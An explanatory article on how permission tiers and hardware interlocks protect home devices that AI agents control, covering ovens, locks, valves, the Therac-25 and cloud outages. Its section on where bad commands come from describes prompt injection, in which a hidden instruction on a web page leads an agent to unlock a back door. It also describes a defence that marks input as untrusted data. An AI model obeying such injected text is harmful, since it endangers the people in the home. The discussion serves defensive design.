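# Permission Tiers and Hardware Interlocks for AI Agents That Control Home Devices

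## How a command reaches a device and what can stop it

Permission tiers and hardware interlocks are two kinds of protection for household devices that AI agents can control, such as door locks, ovens, heaters, valves and alarms. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, to choose and issue commands itself. Permission tiers sort device actions by whether the agent may carry them out unattended, only after a person confirms, or not at all. An interlock is a mechanism in the device that blocks or stops a dangerous state whatever command arrives. For example, a switch cuts the power when someone opens a running microwave oven.

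Agents rarely send commands straight to a device. They usually send them to a platform, a service that passes commands to devices of many makes. Platforms include Google Home, Amazon Alexa, Apple Home, Samsung's SmartThings and Home Assistant, which is open-source software that owners can run on a computer at home. Many agents reach a platform through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for calling outside tools. Google's *MCP Reference* defines a tool as a function that a server offers to an AI application so that the application can act in the real world. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google Home now accepts outside agents through MCP.

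### One command, from the agent to the heating element

When someone types "preheat the oven to 200 °C", the agent receives the sentence along with information about the home's devices and instructions from its developer. Those instructions are the first thing that can stop the command. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of smart-home agents, instructs the agent to act at once if the context points to a single device, function and value, and otherwise to reply with one clarifying question. Even "the oven" can be ambiguous. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Device Library Specification* (2025), which defines the device types in the smart-home standard Matter, models an oven as one or more heated cabinets, each with its own temperature control, so a double oven has two controls that the agent could set to 200 °C. Developers can also write refusals into the instructions, such as a rule against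 starting a cooker when the house is empty. The model usually follows these instructions, but nothing forces it to.

If the agent goes ahead, it calls a tool. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes a setup in which the platform offers the tools and an AI app such as Claude or ChatGPT calls them. Claude asks the user before it uses one of these tools, unless the user has chosen to always allow it. The app handles this confirmation, so the platform receives a tool call whether the user approved that particular call or had already chosen to always allow the tool.

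The platform then applies its own permissions. In Home Assistant, one set of tools controls only the devices that the owner has exposed to voice assistants, so an agent confined to that set cannot control an oven the owner has not exposed. Another set can perform any action and requires an administrator account. A read-only setting removes every tool that can change something. Permissions can also expire. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) cites HearthNet's "execution lease", which lets an agent act only while it holds a time-limited authorisation. In *Device Context Protocol* (2026), a design for small devices, software between the model and the device checks each call and sends nothing to the device if the check fails.

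The command can travel from the platform to the device over the internet through the manufacturer's cloud, or through a hub in the home using Matter. Google's *Interoperability* covers both routes for ovens. On the cloud route, the user's request becomes a short message. The example in Google's *Smart Home Oven Guide* contains a request number, a device number, the command SetTemperature and the value 200. A request without a temperature, such as "preheat the oven", becomes a simple "on" command if the oven supports that. Neither example includes who spoke, what the agent had been reading or whether anyone is in the kitchen.

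The manufacturer's cloud can refuse a command outside the appliance's limits. Google's sample oven accepts 65 to 288 °C, so the cloud could refuse a request for 300 °C. If the command arrives through Matter, the oven checks its access control list, which sets out what each sender may do with each function, and rejects a sender without the right entry. The oven may also lack the command, because the Matter specification allows ovens to support fewer remote commands where regional safety rules restrict them.

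The command next reaches the appliance's own controller, where it is often blocked by a setting that only a person in the kitchen can change. Home Connect's *States*, part of the programmers' documentation for Bosch and Siemens appliances, describes a remote-start permission that outside software can switch off but that somebody must switch on at the appliance. The permission usually lapses after 24 hours. A separate flag shows whether somebody is currently pressing buttons or opening the door. According to Home Assistant's *Set a program on a Miele oven*, the owner must first put many Miele appliances into a mobile-start or remote-control mode, and an oven can still reject the program, in which case the user sees an error. Certain modes can be started only at the oven itself, according to *Remote start*, from the manual of a Home Connect oven.

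The oven starts heating only at this stage, under its operating control, which is the thermostat or electronic controller that runs it in normal use. *Testing Procedures*, a page from a range's service manual, explains how one electronic controller holds a temperature. The electrical resistance of a sensor in the cavity rises as the oven warms, and the controller converts that resistance into a temperature and switches relays on and off to stay at the set value. Heating takes time, so the "success" reply in Google's example, which arrives with the target at 200 °C and the oven at 100 °C, means only that the oven has accepted the target.

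The operating control can also stop the heating. When the controller in that manual detects certain faults, such as one in the temperature sensor, it removes power from the relays, sounds an alarm and displays a code. For one such sensor, *OVEN DOOR LOCK SYSTEM* lists a resistance below 550 ohms as a short circuit and one above 3,000 ohms as a broken circuit.

If an oven's relay sticks in the on position, the element keeps heating whatever the controller does. A protective control is a separate part that acts only when the operating control has failed. *How to Check Thermal Components on a Stove, Oven, or Range*, by the repair firm UpFix, describes two of them. One is a round high-limit thermostat on the back wall of the cavity or on the broil element's housing. The other is a thermal fuse, a small metal can with two wires, on the rear panel or the control-board bracket. Excess heat opens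 the circuit at either part. Neither has a network connection, so an agent cannot send it commands. The International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for household controls, *Automatic electrical controls* (2022), has a separate clause on protective controls.

### What tiers and interlocks respond to

A device that rejects a command usually returns a reason, and Google's *Errors and exceptions* lists the reasons its platform recognises. Some concern permission: a wrong PIN, remote control switched off, child safety mode, or a ban on remote unlocking. Others concern the state of the machine, such as an open door, a jammed mechanism or a shutdown at extreme temperature. An open oven door blocks the program no matter who gives the command, and closing it clears the error for everyone, whereas a wrong PIN concerns only the person giving the command.

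Tiers, then, depend on who asks and in what circumstances, and interlocks depend only on physical state. A tier can treat the owner differently from a guest, or an occupied house differently from an empty one. It can also grade actions by what could go wrong. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* orders them from ordinary queries, through lighting and air conditioning, camera analysis and door locks, up to high-risk alerts, with stronger confirmation the closer an action comes to physical safety and privacy. (Platforms draw these lines in different places.)

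One way to tell a permission tier from an interlock is to check whether it would also stop a person standing at the appliance. Home Connect's remote-start permission is a tier because it governs only remote commands, even though the oven itself enforces it. By contrast, the laboratory coating machine in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) has interlocks on the path that serves the operators' control panels, and they block the same actions whether a panel or the agent requests them. The agent has no safety logic of its own, and the paper describes it as bounded "by construction rather than by instruction".

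That firmness has a drawback. The coating machine's safety layer has no model of the coating process, so a recipe can be harmless to the machine and still produce a useless mirror. Ovens have the same limitation. If an oven is at 200 °C with a plastic chopping board inside, neither its sensor nor its high-limit thermostat detects a problem. A person who looked inside would stop the oven, and a rule requiring someone in the kitchen would at least give them the chance.

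Permission tiers and hardware interlocks cannot replace each other because they need information that is available at different points along the command's path. By the time a command reaches the oven, it is little more than a number, without the facts a tier needs. The agent, in turn, cannot reliably detect a stuck relay. Tiers therefore have to act mostly before the command reaches the heating circuit, and interlocks have to act at the circuit itself.

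### The safe direction is not always "off"

An interlock needs a safe state to fall back on. For a cooktop that state is clearly "off", and the Matter specification requires a cooktop's remote on/off function to accept only that command. It mentions the case of somebody who leaves home with the cooktop still on. Where one command is nearly always safe, designers can provide it and leave out its opposite.

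A front door has no state that is always safe, because an unlocked door can let in a burglar and a locked one may delay firefighters or keep a child outside in the cold. The lock's motor and bolt work equally well in both directions, and a sensor on the bolt cannot detect which of these situations is occurring.

Whether a heater is safer on or off depends on the weather and on who is at home. *From Ideal to Real* (2026), a study of language models in smart-home safety testing, includes a rule that turns the heater on when people are at home or asleep and the temperature falls below a minimum. A second rule turns the heater off, but its wording doesn't match its formal version. In words, the heater should go off when the room is too warm "and" nobody is at home, while in the formal version either condition is enough. Only the version in words lets a heater run in a cold, empty house. Turning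 it off there reduces the risk of an unattended fire but may let the pipes freeze in a hard frost. A thermal cut-out switches off an overheating heater in every case, but it doesn't determine whether the heater should otherwise be on or off.

The safe position for a water valve also depends on the situation. Closing the main valve during a leak limits water damage, but if the same pipe feeds fire sprinklers, it also cuts off their water. A fixed mechanism alone cannot determine which position is safe, so the decision depends on a permission tier and the information about the home available to it.

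### Where bad commands come from

A bad command can start with the agent, with an attacker or with the user.

The agent's own mistakes come largely from its language model. Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* explains that such a model predicts the next word and presents wrong predictions as the truth, which is called hallucination. For example, an agent could confuse the units of Google's sample oven, which displays Fahrenheit to the user but takes commands in Celsius. If the agent passes on "350" from an American recipe without converting it, the oven's 288 °C limit catches the error. But if the user wants to keep a dish warm at 200 °F (93 °C) and the agent passes on "200", the oven heats to 200 °C. That is an ordinary baking temperature, so no range check or thermostat will catch the mistake, though a person reading a confirmation prompt might.

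Attackers can still steal a password or break into an account, but agents also give them a new method, prompt injection. They hide instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if the user had given them. For example, an agent that opens a web page to look up a baking temperature could find a hidden instruction to unlock the back door. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) addresses both hallucination and prompt injection with a set of hand-written tools that limits what the agent can do after it has gone wrong. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025) puts markers around typed input and tells the model to treat everything between them as untrusted data, but it still calls for safeguards in the devices that hold "regardless of LLM output".

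Users also make careless requests, such as preheating an oven without checking what is inside. Other requests are malicious, and these may come from users with valid accounts. The test cases in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) include disabling carbon monoxide detectors, harassing a former partner through access the user has kept, and using smart controls to pressure a tenant to pay rent.

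Each safeguard on the path helps against some of these sources more than others:

| Safeguard | Agent's mistake | Attacker | User's poor request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | Can lead to a question when a request is unclear | Weak: injected text competes with them | Can lead the agent to decline |
| Platform's permission | Keeps errors away from devices outside the agent's reach | Limits what a hijacked agent can do | Helps only if the user lacks the permission or the platform bars the action for everyone |
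| Confirmation prompt | Works if the person spots the error | Works if the person notices an action nobody asked for | Weak: the prompt goes to the person who made the request |
| Device's access list | Little help when the platform has valid access | Stops unknown senders, but not a hijacked agent with valid access | Little help when the user has valid access |
| Operating control | Rejects impossible values and stops on faults that it detects | Same | Same |
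| Protective control | Cuts power on overheating | Same | Same |

The last two rows are the same, which is both the main strength of interlocks and their limit. If a landlord turns off a tenant's heating in January, a thermal cut-out won't respond, because the radiator is cold rather than overheated. The remaining protections are a refusal by the agent, a platform rule that bars the action no matter who requests it, or a wall control that the tenant can use and the landlord cannot override.

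## Interlocks that work without software

Most older household interlocks, like the thermal cut-out, need no software. A physical change moves a spring, magnet or piece of metal, which opens a circuit or closes a valve.

### Five household interlocks

The thermal fuse in an oven or heater is wired in series with the heating element, so the element's current passes through it. In a common type, a solid pellet holds a spring compressed. When heat melts the pellet, the spring moves, the contacts separate and the current stops. Simpler types are a strip or wire that melts. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for thermal links, the technical name for thermal fuses, can also apply to these simpler types, as long as the molten material cannot make the equipment unsafe (IEC, 2015). A thermal fuse works once, and then somebody has to replace it.

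A thermal cut-out can work many times. It usually contains a slightly domed disc made of two metals that expand by different amounts. At a set temperature, the disc snaps the other way and pushes the contacts open. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Household and Similar Electrical Appliances* (2024), identical to the IEC's 2020 general appliance safety standard, specifies that the user must not be able to alter a cut-out's setting. Some cut-outs restore the current once the appliance has cooled, while others stay open until somebody resets them by hand or replaces a part.

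The type of reset matters most when nobody is at home. Suppose a heater's relay sticks on and a self-resetting cut-out opens and closes every ten minutes. According to the IEC's guide to temperature controls, manufacturers declare between 300 and 10,000 cycles for such cut-outs, depending on the appliance. At one cycle every ten minutes, 300 cycles last about two days and 10,000 last about ten weeks, and the relay is still stuck when the cut-out reaches its declared limit. A manual-reset cut-out keeps the heater off until somebody resets it by hand. The guide also describes a voltage-maintained cut-out, which stays open until somebody disconnects the appliance from the supply.

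Fuses and cut-outs sense the temperature only where they are mounted. A pan of oil left on a hob can catch fire while the hob stays within its normal temperature range. An ordinary cut-out protects the hob's own glass and wiring, though some newer hobs have a sensor that touches the base of the pan.

A microwave oven usually has three switches behind its door latch. Two of them cut the supply to the magnetron, the part that generates the microwaves, when the door opens. If those two stick closed, opening the door makes the third, a monitor switch, short-circuit the supply and blow the oven's fuse. Normally the switches reset when the door closes, and the oven waits for somebody to press start. If the fuse has blown, the oven needs a repair. The switches detect only the latch's position, so they do not respond to an empty oven, a metal fork or burning popcorn.

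On many gas hobs, the flame heats a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that produces a small voltage when hot. The voltage is only a few hundredths of a volt, but it lets an electromagnet hold the gas valve open against a spring. If the flame goes out, the junction cools, the magnet weakens and the spring shuts the valve, typically within about a minute. The gas stays off until somebody holds the knob in and relights the burner. Most modern boilers instead pass a tiny current through the flame, and an electronic controller closes the valve if the current stops. Both systems detect a missing flame, but not a gas leak before the valve, a pan boiling dry over a healthy flame, or a flame that burns badly and gives off carbon monoxide.

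Portable heaters often have a tip-over switch, either a plunger under the base or a weight hanging inside. If the heater falls, the plunger drops or the weight swings, and the contacts cut power to the element. On many models the heat comes back as soon as somebody stands the heater up. The switch detects only tilt, so an upright heater a hand's width from a curtain keeps running.

A self-cleaning oven burns off grease at nearly 500 °C. A small motor usually drives a bolt that locks the door, and a switch closes when the bolt is fully engaged. The oven starts the cleaning heat only after that switch closes. It keeps the door locked until the cavity has cooled, to around 300 °C on many models, then unlocks it automatically. The latch does not detect a pan or a pool of fat inside, which can burn behind the locked door. In many ovens the controller that runs the heating also drives the bolt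 and reads its switch, so this interlock depends partly on software.

### Operating controls, protective controls and classes A, B and C

In a room heater, the thermostat is the operating control and the cut-out is the protective control. The switch that turns off a kettle when the water boils is also an operating control according to the IEC's guide, because boiling water is the kettle's normal function.

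Laboratories test whether the protective control works on its own. Under the appliance standard, they short-circuit any control that limits the temperature in normal use, one at a time if there are several. They then leave the appliance on until a manual-reset cut-out opens or conditions become steady. Other tests restrict heat loss from the appliance, including one run at 1.24 times its rated power. The circuit breaker in the house wiring does not count as protection in these tests.

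These tests were designed with broken thermostats in mind, but they are also relevant to agents. An agent that constantly calls for heat can do no more harm to the heating circuit than a thermostat with shorted contacts, and the appliance has already passed that test. The test does not cover objects the user has left on top of the appliance.

Electronics blurred the division, because one chip can run the heating and also watch for overheating. An annex to IEC 60730-1, the general standard for household controls, therefore grades each control function by how far safety depends on it. The testing company Intertek (2026) describes three classes:

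- Class A functions are not there for safety. A room thermostat is one example given by the chip maker Renesas.
- Class B functions prevent fire, electric shock or injury, and must still work after a single fault. Renesas lists thermal cut-offs and the door locks of washing machines.
- Class C functions prevent special hazards such as explosions, and must tolerate a second fault as well. The IEC's guide gives water heaters as a case where an electronic cut-out may need this class.

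Intertek defines class C software by the kind of hazard, while Microchip's *Software Classes* defines it as software that prevents hazards without help from other protective devices. The difference can matter when an appliance has a mechanical cut-out to back up its software. The 2020 appliance standard no longer uses the names "software class B" and "software class C". It lists the faults that software must handle in two tables, one general and one stricter.

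### When the protective function is itself software

If a manufacturer replaces the metal disc with a temperature sensor and a few lines of code that switch off the heater, it must then show that the code will still work when the electronics around it fail.

According to Intertek, the designer first lists how each hardware component could fail and what would follow, and the laboratory then creates some of those faults to check the analysis. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists the faults to consider, including a disconnected component, a short circuit between two terminals of an electronic part, and any possible output from a microprocessor, except those the designer can show are unlikely.

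A failed protective circuit may go unnoticed for years, so the standard requires laboratories to put a fault into the circuit deliberately. If the appliance still runs, they repeat the original test, such as the one with the shorted thermostat. To pass, the appliance must either stop working after the first fault or stay safe through both faults. Laboratories also apply static discharges, radio interference and surges of up to 4,000 volts to check that these do not disable the protection.

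Under both fault tables, the software has to detect its own errors before the appliance becomes unsafe. Under the general table, a single processor can do this by testing itself periodically, for example by checking that its memory has not changed and that its clock runs at the right speed. The stricter table requires either self-tests with additional monitoring or two channels that compare their results.

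The designer also writes a specification for each safety function and its response time, checks the code against the design, reports the test results and tracks versions. Any later change needs an analysis of how it could affect safety.

For connected appliances, the standard also requires the manufacturer to keep network communication code in separate modules from the safety code, and to protect the safety code and its data from alteration by the user. An agent that can set an oven's temperature should therefore have no way to change the temperature at which the oven's software cut-out acts. Safe operation must not depend on remote communication, and in case of doubt the laboratory runs the tests with the connection disabled. The appliance must also detect messages with values outside the expected range. The 2026 edition of the IEC's standard for temperature controls explicitly includes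 controls that people operate from a computer or smartphone.

### The Therac-25

The best-known case of software replacing hardware interlocks is the Therac-25, a cancer treatment machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. The machine treated patients with either an electron beam or X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, so firing the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position could cause a massive overdose.

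According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, software on the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 only made the machines easier to operate by hand. The Therac-25 ran entirely under software control, and its designers left out many of the hardware interlocks. Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents* adds that the first safety analysis did not include the software, even though safety now depended almost entirely on it.

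After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the manufacturer suspected a faulty turntable switch and modified its machines. It modified the one at the hospital in Yakima, Washington, in September 1985. That December, as Leveson and Turner recount, a woman treated there developed red stripes on her hip. Her treatment continued, and nobody recognised that the machine had malfunctioned until after later accidents elsewhere.

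Two of those accidents happened in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. An operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The screen showed the correction, but part of the program had not registered it, and the machine fired with the wrong combination of settings. The last accident, at Yakima in January 1987, happened because the program skipped a check of the turntable's position whenever a counter stood at zero, which it did on every 256th pass.

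The Therac-20 had the same editing error in its software as the machine in Tyler. On the Therac-20, the error blew fuses but injured nobody, because separate hardware circuits stopped the beam. The two cases are close to a controlled comparison of the same software error with and without a hardware interlock.

The manufacturer's eventual repairs included a hardware circuit that measured the radiation and halted the beam after a single pulse if the level was unsafe. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. Because the circuit measured the radiation itself, it did not have to identify which program error had occurred.

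Leveson and Turner point out that coding errors like those in the Therac-25 are an unusual cause of computer-related accidents. More often, the software does what its designers specified, but they left out or mishandled a condition. A hardware interlock can have the same weakness, as the tip-over switch next to the curtain illustrates. Leveson, in *The Therac-25*, found that thirty years after the accidents, software often controlled the hardware backups that still existed. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, notes that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents, so less is known about how the manufacturer developed the software than about what the machine did.

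### What independence is worth

A separate cut-out helps because two parts have to fail before the oven overheats. To see how much it helps, suppose that an oven is used for 15 years, and that each year its operating control has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking on and its cut-out has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing so that it can't open. These are round numbers for illustration, not measured rates.

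Without a cut-out, the chance of a runaway oven over 15 years is about 15 × 0.1% = 1.5%, or 1 in 67. With an independent cut-out, the chance that both parts fail is 1.5% × 1.5% = 0.0225%.

The order in which the two devices fail also matters. If the operating control fails first, a manual-reset cut-out turns off the heat and the owner learns that something is wrong. If the cut-out fails first, the oven works normally and nobody notices until the operating control fails as well. Only the second order is dangerous, and it makes up half of the cases, so the chance of a runaway is about 0.011%, or 1 oven in 9,000. The cut-out makes a runaway about 130 times less likely.

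Suppose that 5% of the operating control's failures also disable the cut-out, for example because a power surge welds both sets of contacts. These shared failures alone contribute 5% × 1.5% = 0.075% to the chance of a runaway. Together with the independent failures, they bring it to about 1 in 1,200, more than seven times the earlier figure. A better cut-out would hardly help, because even one that never failed by itself would leave the 1 in 1,300 risk from shared failures.

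In some designs, the thermostat and the cut-out share far more than that. If the cut-out works by signalling the controller to open the same relay that the thermostat uses, a welded relay defeats both. If welded relays cause half of all stuck-on failures, the chance of a runaway is at least 0.75%. Although the parts list shows two safeguards, the cut-out then halves the risk at best.

### Which commands interlocks stop

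For each of the five interlocks, there is a dangerous command that it stops and a similar one that passes:

| Interlock | Stops | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal fuse or cut-out | Running a fan heater with its air inlet blocked until it overheats | Heating a hob under a forgotten pan of oil |
| Microwave door switches | Starting the oven with the door open | Heating a bread roll for half an hour |
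| Flame-sensing gas valve | Keeping the gas on with no flame, after a short delay | Leaving a lit burner under an empty pan |
| Tip-over switch | Heating while the heater lies on its side | Heating next to a curtain |
| Self-cleaning oven latch | Starting a cleaning cycle with the door open | Starting one with a plastic tray inside |

Every command in the right-hand column keeps the device within its normal range. The danger comes from something near or inside the device that the interlock does not measure. Rules for remote starting address part of this gap by requiring somebody to prepare the appliance first.

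No interlock of this kind blocks other bad commands, such as unlocking the door for a burglar or turning off the heating in a hard frost.

An agent could reset an interlock by accident. The Bureau of Indian Standards text counts disconnecting an appliance from the mains as a manual reset, which made sense when someone had to walk over and pull out the plug. If a heater with a voltage-maintained cut-out runs from a smart plug, an agent that finds the room cold might switch the plug off and on again. Once the heater has cooled, this clears the cut-out and restarts the heater with nobody in the room. A thermal fuse or a cut-out with a reset button on the heater avoids this problem.

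## What locks, valves and heaters do when power or the network fails

A device that loses power or its connection usually cannot receive new commands, and its design determines what happens next. A fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power, and a fail-secure lock stays locked. For a heater or a gas valve, fail-safe means shutting off. Many household devices instead stay as they were, with the bolt in or out and the valve open or closed.

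For locks, "fail safe" and "fail secure" apply only to the outside of the door. iDigHardware's door hardware guide *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure* (2012) notes that most locks of either type let people leave at any time.

### Locks, valves and relays

A door latch normally slides into a metal part of the frame called the strike. An electric strike has a movable piece that can let the door open while the latch is still out. Power releases this piece in a fail-secure strike and holds it in place in a fail-safe strike. Greene explains in *Decoded* that the inside handle pulls back the latch itself, so people can get out whether or not the strike has released.

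A magnetic lock has an electromagnet on the frame that grips a steel plate on the door. It can only be fail-safe, because the magnet releases the plate when it loses power. *Fail Safe versus Fail Secure*, from the lock manufacturer HES, names magnetic locks as the exception to the rule that people can always exit freely. The lock has no latch for a handle to pull back, so something has to cut the magnet's power before anyone can leave.

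Most smart home locks are battery-powered deadbolts. The motor needs power only while it moves the bolt, so a flat battery leaves the bolt where it was. Someone inside can still move the bolt by hand with the thumb turn, a knob connected to it. Google's *Troubleshoot Nest × Yale Lock locking or unlocking problems* recommends this to anyone indoors who needs to lock or unlock the door right away. Someone outside needs a key, though some models without a keyhole instead have contacts for a 9-volt battery, which powers the keypad long enough to enter a code.

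Valves come in two main types. A spring-return valve, like the flame-sensing valve on a gas hob and usually the gas valve in a boiler, shuts when its current stops. A motor-driven valve turns a ball with a hole through it, and the ball stays in position without power. Many smart shut-off valves for water work this way, though some have a backup battery that can close them in a power cut.

A heater's relay also has a spring, which opens the contacts when the relay loses power. But the contacts carry a heavy current, and sparks can weld them together. If that happens, the heater stops during a power cut but starts again when the power returns, whatever the thermostat's setting, and runs until a protective control cuts it off. Losing the network does not open the relay.

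### Why doors must open from the inside

The International Building Code is a model code that US states and cities adopt. iDigHardware's *2021 International Building Code* (2021) reproduces its rule that exit doors must open easily from the inside, without a key or unusual skill or strength. Unlatching the door may take only one motion, with exceptions for places such as prisons. Montana Department of Labor and Industry's *2021 IRC Means of Egress* (2024) quotes nearly the same rule from the residential code, for the exit door that every house must have.

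Fine Homebuilding's *Emergency Escape and Rescue Openings* (2019) explains why a similar rule applies to escape windows. People behave very differently when they are "panicked, half-asleep, and sucking in smoke", and may be unable to find a key, remember a code or open an app.

According to Jaspector, a commercial guide to the code, the residential rule allows a deadbolt with a thumb turn but not one that needs a key on both sides. A lock that opened from the inside only through an app or an agent would also violate the rule, for the same reason.

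The rule covers only exit. iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) distinguishes exit from entry for magnetic locks and other special locks that must release in a power failure. Door Security + Safety (2022), a trade magazine, describes ordinary electrified locks that let people out whatever the state of the access control system. The thumb turn therefore lets people indoors get out even if an agent mistakenly sends a "lock" command or the battery is flat, but it doesn't help a child locked outside.

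### Escape, burglary, floods and frozen pipes

The thumb turn largely lets a door keep burglars out without trapping people inside, because they can leave while it stays locked from the outside. Some owners still want a key on both sides, partly because a burglar who breaks a pane beside the door may be able to reach the thumb turn. A fail-safe lock on the outside would be a poor choice for a front door, since a burglar could open it by cutting the power.

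Water and heating have no such simple solution. In a winter power cut, the gas valve shuts and the boiler stops, which prevents a gas leak, but the pipes can freeze. A split pipe may not leak until the ice thaws. A motor-driven water valve that was open when the power failed stays open, and without a backup battery it cannot close when a leak sensor detects water. A valve that shuts whenever the power fails would limit the flood, but it would also cut off the house's water during every brief power cut.

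Cold weather and power cuts often come together. Bloomberg Government's *Post-Storm Freeze to Test US Power Grids as Demand Surges* (2026) reported that more than 800,000 US homes and businesses had no electricity after an ice storm in January 2026 and that severe cold was likely to last all week.

### Four kinds of failure

An app may show a device as "offline" after any of four failures. When mains power fails, the router usually stops too, so a battery lock still has power but loses its connection. A flat battery normally affects only one device. A home network failure cuts off every device that depends on the router. When the manufacturer's cloud fails, commands sent through its servers do not arrive, but the home network still works, so a hub in the home can often control devices through Matter.

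| Typical device | Mains power fails | Battery runs out | Home network fails | Manufacturer's cloud fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery deadbolt | Works by hand and keypad | Bolt stays as it was; thumb turn and key still work | Works by hand and keypad, often also by Bluetooth | Same, but the app may show the wrong state |
| Boiler's gas valve | Shuts | Usually has no battery | Follows the boiler's own controls | Same |
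| Motor-driven water valve | Stays as it was, unless it has a backup battery | No immediate effect if the battery is only a backup | Stays as it was until a person or local sensor operates it | Same |
| Thermostat | Heating usually stops; settings return with the power | Heating usually stops | Follows a stored schedule or holds a temperature | Same |

Thermostats differ most when the network fails. Mysa's *What Happens to Your Schedule During an Outage* (2026) describes a thermostat that continues with the last scheduled event it received. Mysa's *Outage Behavior* (2026) adds that it holds the last set temperature until somebody changes it at the wall or the connection returns. If that temperature was set low because the house was empty, the family comes home to a cold house. A Siemens thermostat instead switches to "Comfort" mode whenever it has no network connection or valid time. That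 protects the pipes better but may heat an empty house for days.

### The Nest fault of January 2016

In January 2016, many Nest thermostats in the United States shut down during a cold spell. NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, a reprinted New York Times column, describes one home where the thermostat was set to 70 °F (21 °C) overnight. At 4 a.m. the baby's room was 64 °F (18 °C) and the thermostat was off.

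Nest's co-founder Matt Rogers blamed a December software update with a bug that did not appear for about two weeks. The update drained thermostat batteries in many homes at once, whereas batteries normally fail one home at a time. Fortune (2016) says it affected only the second-generation model, while 9to5Google's *Nest software bug shuts down smart thermostats for many customers* (2016) says it affected all three generations.

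Nest said it had fixed the problem for 99.5% of customers. The fix could take nine steps, including removing the thermostat from the wall, charging it by USB for 15 minutes, and later charging it again for at least an hour. Nobody could do this remotely for an empty holiday home.

The thermostats failed with the heating off, which was safe with respect to fire but unsafe for a baby or for pipes that could freeze. A separate frost thermostat, a switch that turns on the heating near freezing point, can cover this kind of failure as long as the boiler has power. The Fortune writer's Nest had a different fault, which turned the heating up from 68 to 76 °F (20 to 24 °C) in the middle of the night.

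### The cloud outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services, which runs servers for many other companies, had an outage that began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted about 14 and a half hours, according to its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Two automated processes that update internet address records interfered with each other and left the record for the company's DynamoDB database service empty. Staff had to repair the record by hand. The database recovered in under three hours, but other services that relied on it took much longer.

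The affected customers included owners of Eight Sleep's Pod, a mattress cover that heats and cools the bed. According to the AI Incident Database, the Pod had no offline mode and stayed at its last active setting. BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) quotes a user who wrote that his girlfriend's side had set itself to 110 °F (43 °C) and would not turn down. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that other beds stayed in a sitting position and that one woman had to unplug hers. Unplugging a bed stops the heating but cannot lower a motorized base.

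Eight Sleep's chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised on 20 October, and the next day the company began releasing a mode that lets the app control the bed over Bluetooth. Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof* explains that the mode starts automatically if the bed loses Wi-Fi for five minutes, but company staff have to switch it on if the cloud fails. Users can then turn the bed off, change the temperature and flatten the base, but automatic functions such as the bedtime schedule still need the connection.

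### Later outages

Thermostat manufacturers reported milder consequences in 2026. During a Resideo outage of about 20 hours in February, owners could still use the thermostat directly, according to a company notice in IsDown's *TCC App & Web Portal* (2026). During a two-hour outage in March, Ecobee told owners that schedules and manual control would continue, according to IsDown's *Interruption to Thermostat Online Services* (2026). The manufacturers issued both notices during the outages, so the notices are better evidence of the intended design than of what happened in every home.

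An outage at the pet-feeder company Petlibro on 11 and 12 August 2026 lasted about 38 hours, according to the timeline in *An Update From York Wu, Petlibro Founder and CEO*. Wu wrote that scheduled routines had worked without the app for the vast majority of devices, but he gave no count of failures. Owners' accounts in TechSpot's *Petlibro outage left some smart feeders offline and pets missing scheduled meals* (2026) differed from Wu's, and some owners were away from home and could not check on their pets.

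Petlibro later explained that some feeders kept time poorly without the cloud, and that power cuts while they were offline could delay meals further. A device that stores its own schedule therefore also needs a reliable clock. Resetting a feeder to reconnect it could also erase its stored schedule.

A device may also keep working while its app reports a failure. Tedee's smart locks still moved during the company's outage of more than ten hours in April 2026, but the app could show an error and the wrong lock status, according to Pingoru's *Smart lock Outage History* (2026).

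Automations that run in the cloud can stop even when every device works. Android Central's *Google Home outage left Nest devices stuck and unresponsive* describes failed voice commands and routines in August 2026. A heater that relied only on such a routine to turn it off at bedtime would stay on.

Cloud services can also end permanently. Google stopped supporting its older Nest thermostats on 25 October 2025. Owners can still control them at the wall, but Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)* warns that Nest Protect smoke alarms disconnect from them and that the emergency shut-off no longer works.

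### When an agent disconnects halfway through a task

Suppose an agent turns on a bathroom heater at 7:00, intending to turn it off at 7:30, and loses its connection at 7:10. If "off" is a separate command, the heater never receives it. HearthNet's expiring authorisation would stop the agent from sending new commands, but would not reverse the one the heater had already carried out.

The simplest solution is to include the duration in the original command, such as "on for 30 minutes". The heater then counts the time itself and switches off at 7:30 without the agent. Matter has commands like this for some devices. For example, a controller can open a water valve for a set number of seconds or unlock a door for a limited time.

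A device can also use a timeout that starts when it loses contact. If a heater expects a signal from the hub every minute and allows five minutes of silence, it switches off at about 7:15. A shorter timeout would switch it off sooner but would also interrupt the heating whenever the Wi-Fi dropped briefly. With either timeout, the heater stays on if the agent crashes while the hub keeps sending signals. If the command includes a duration, the heater switches off when that time ends, whether it has lost contact or the agent has crashed.

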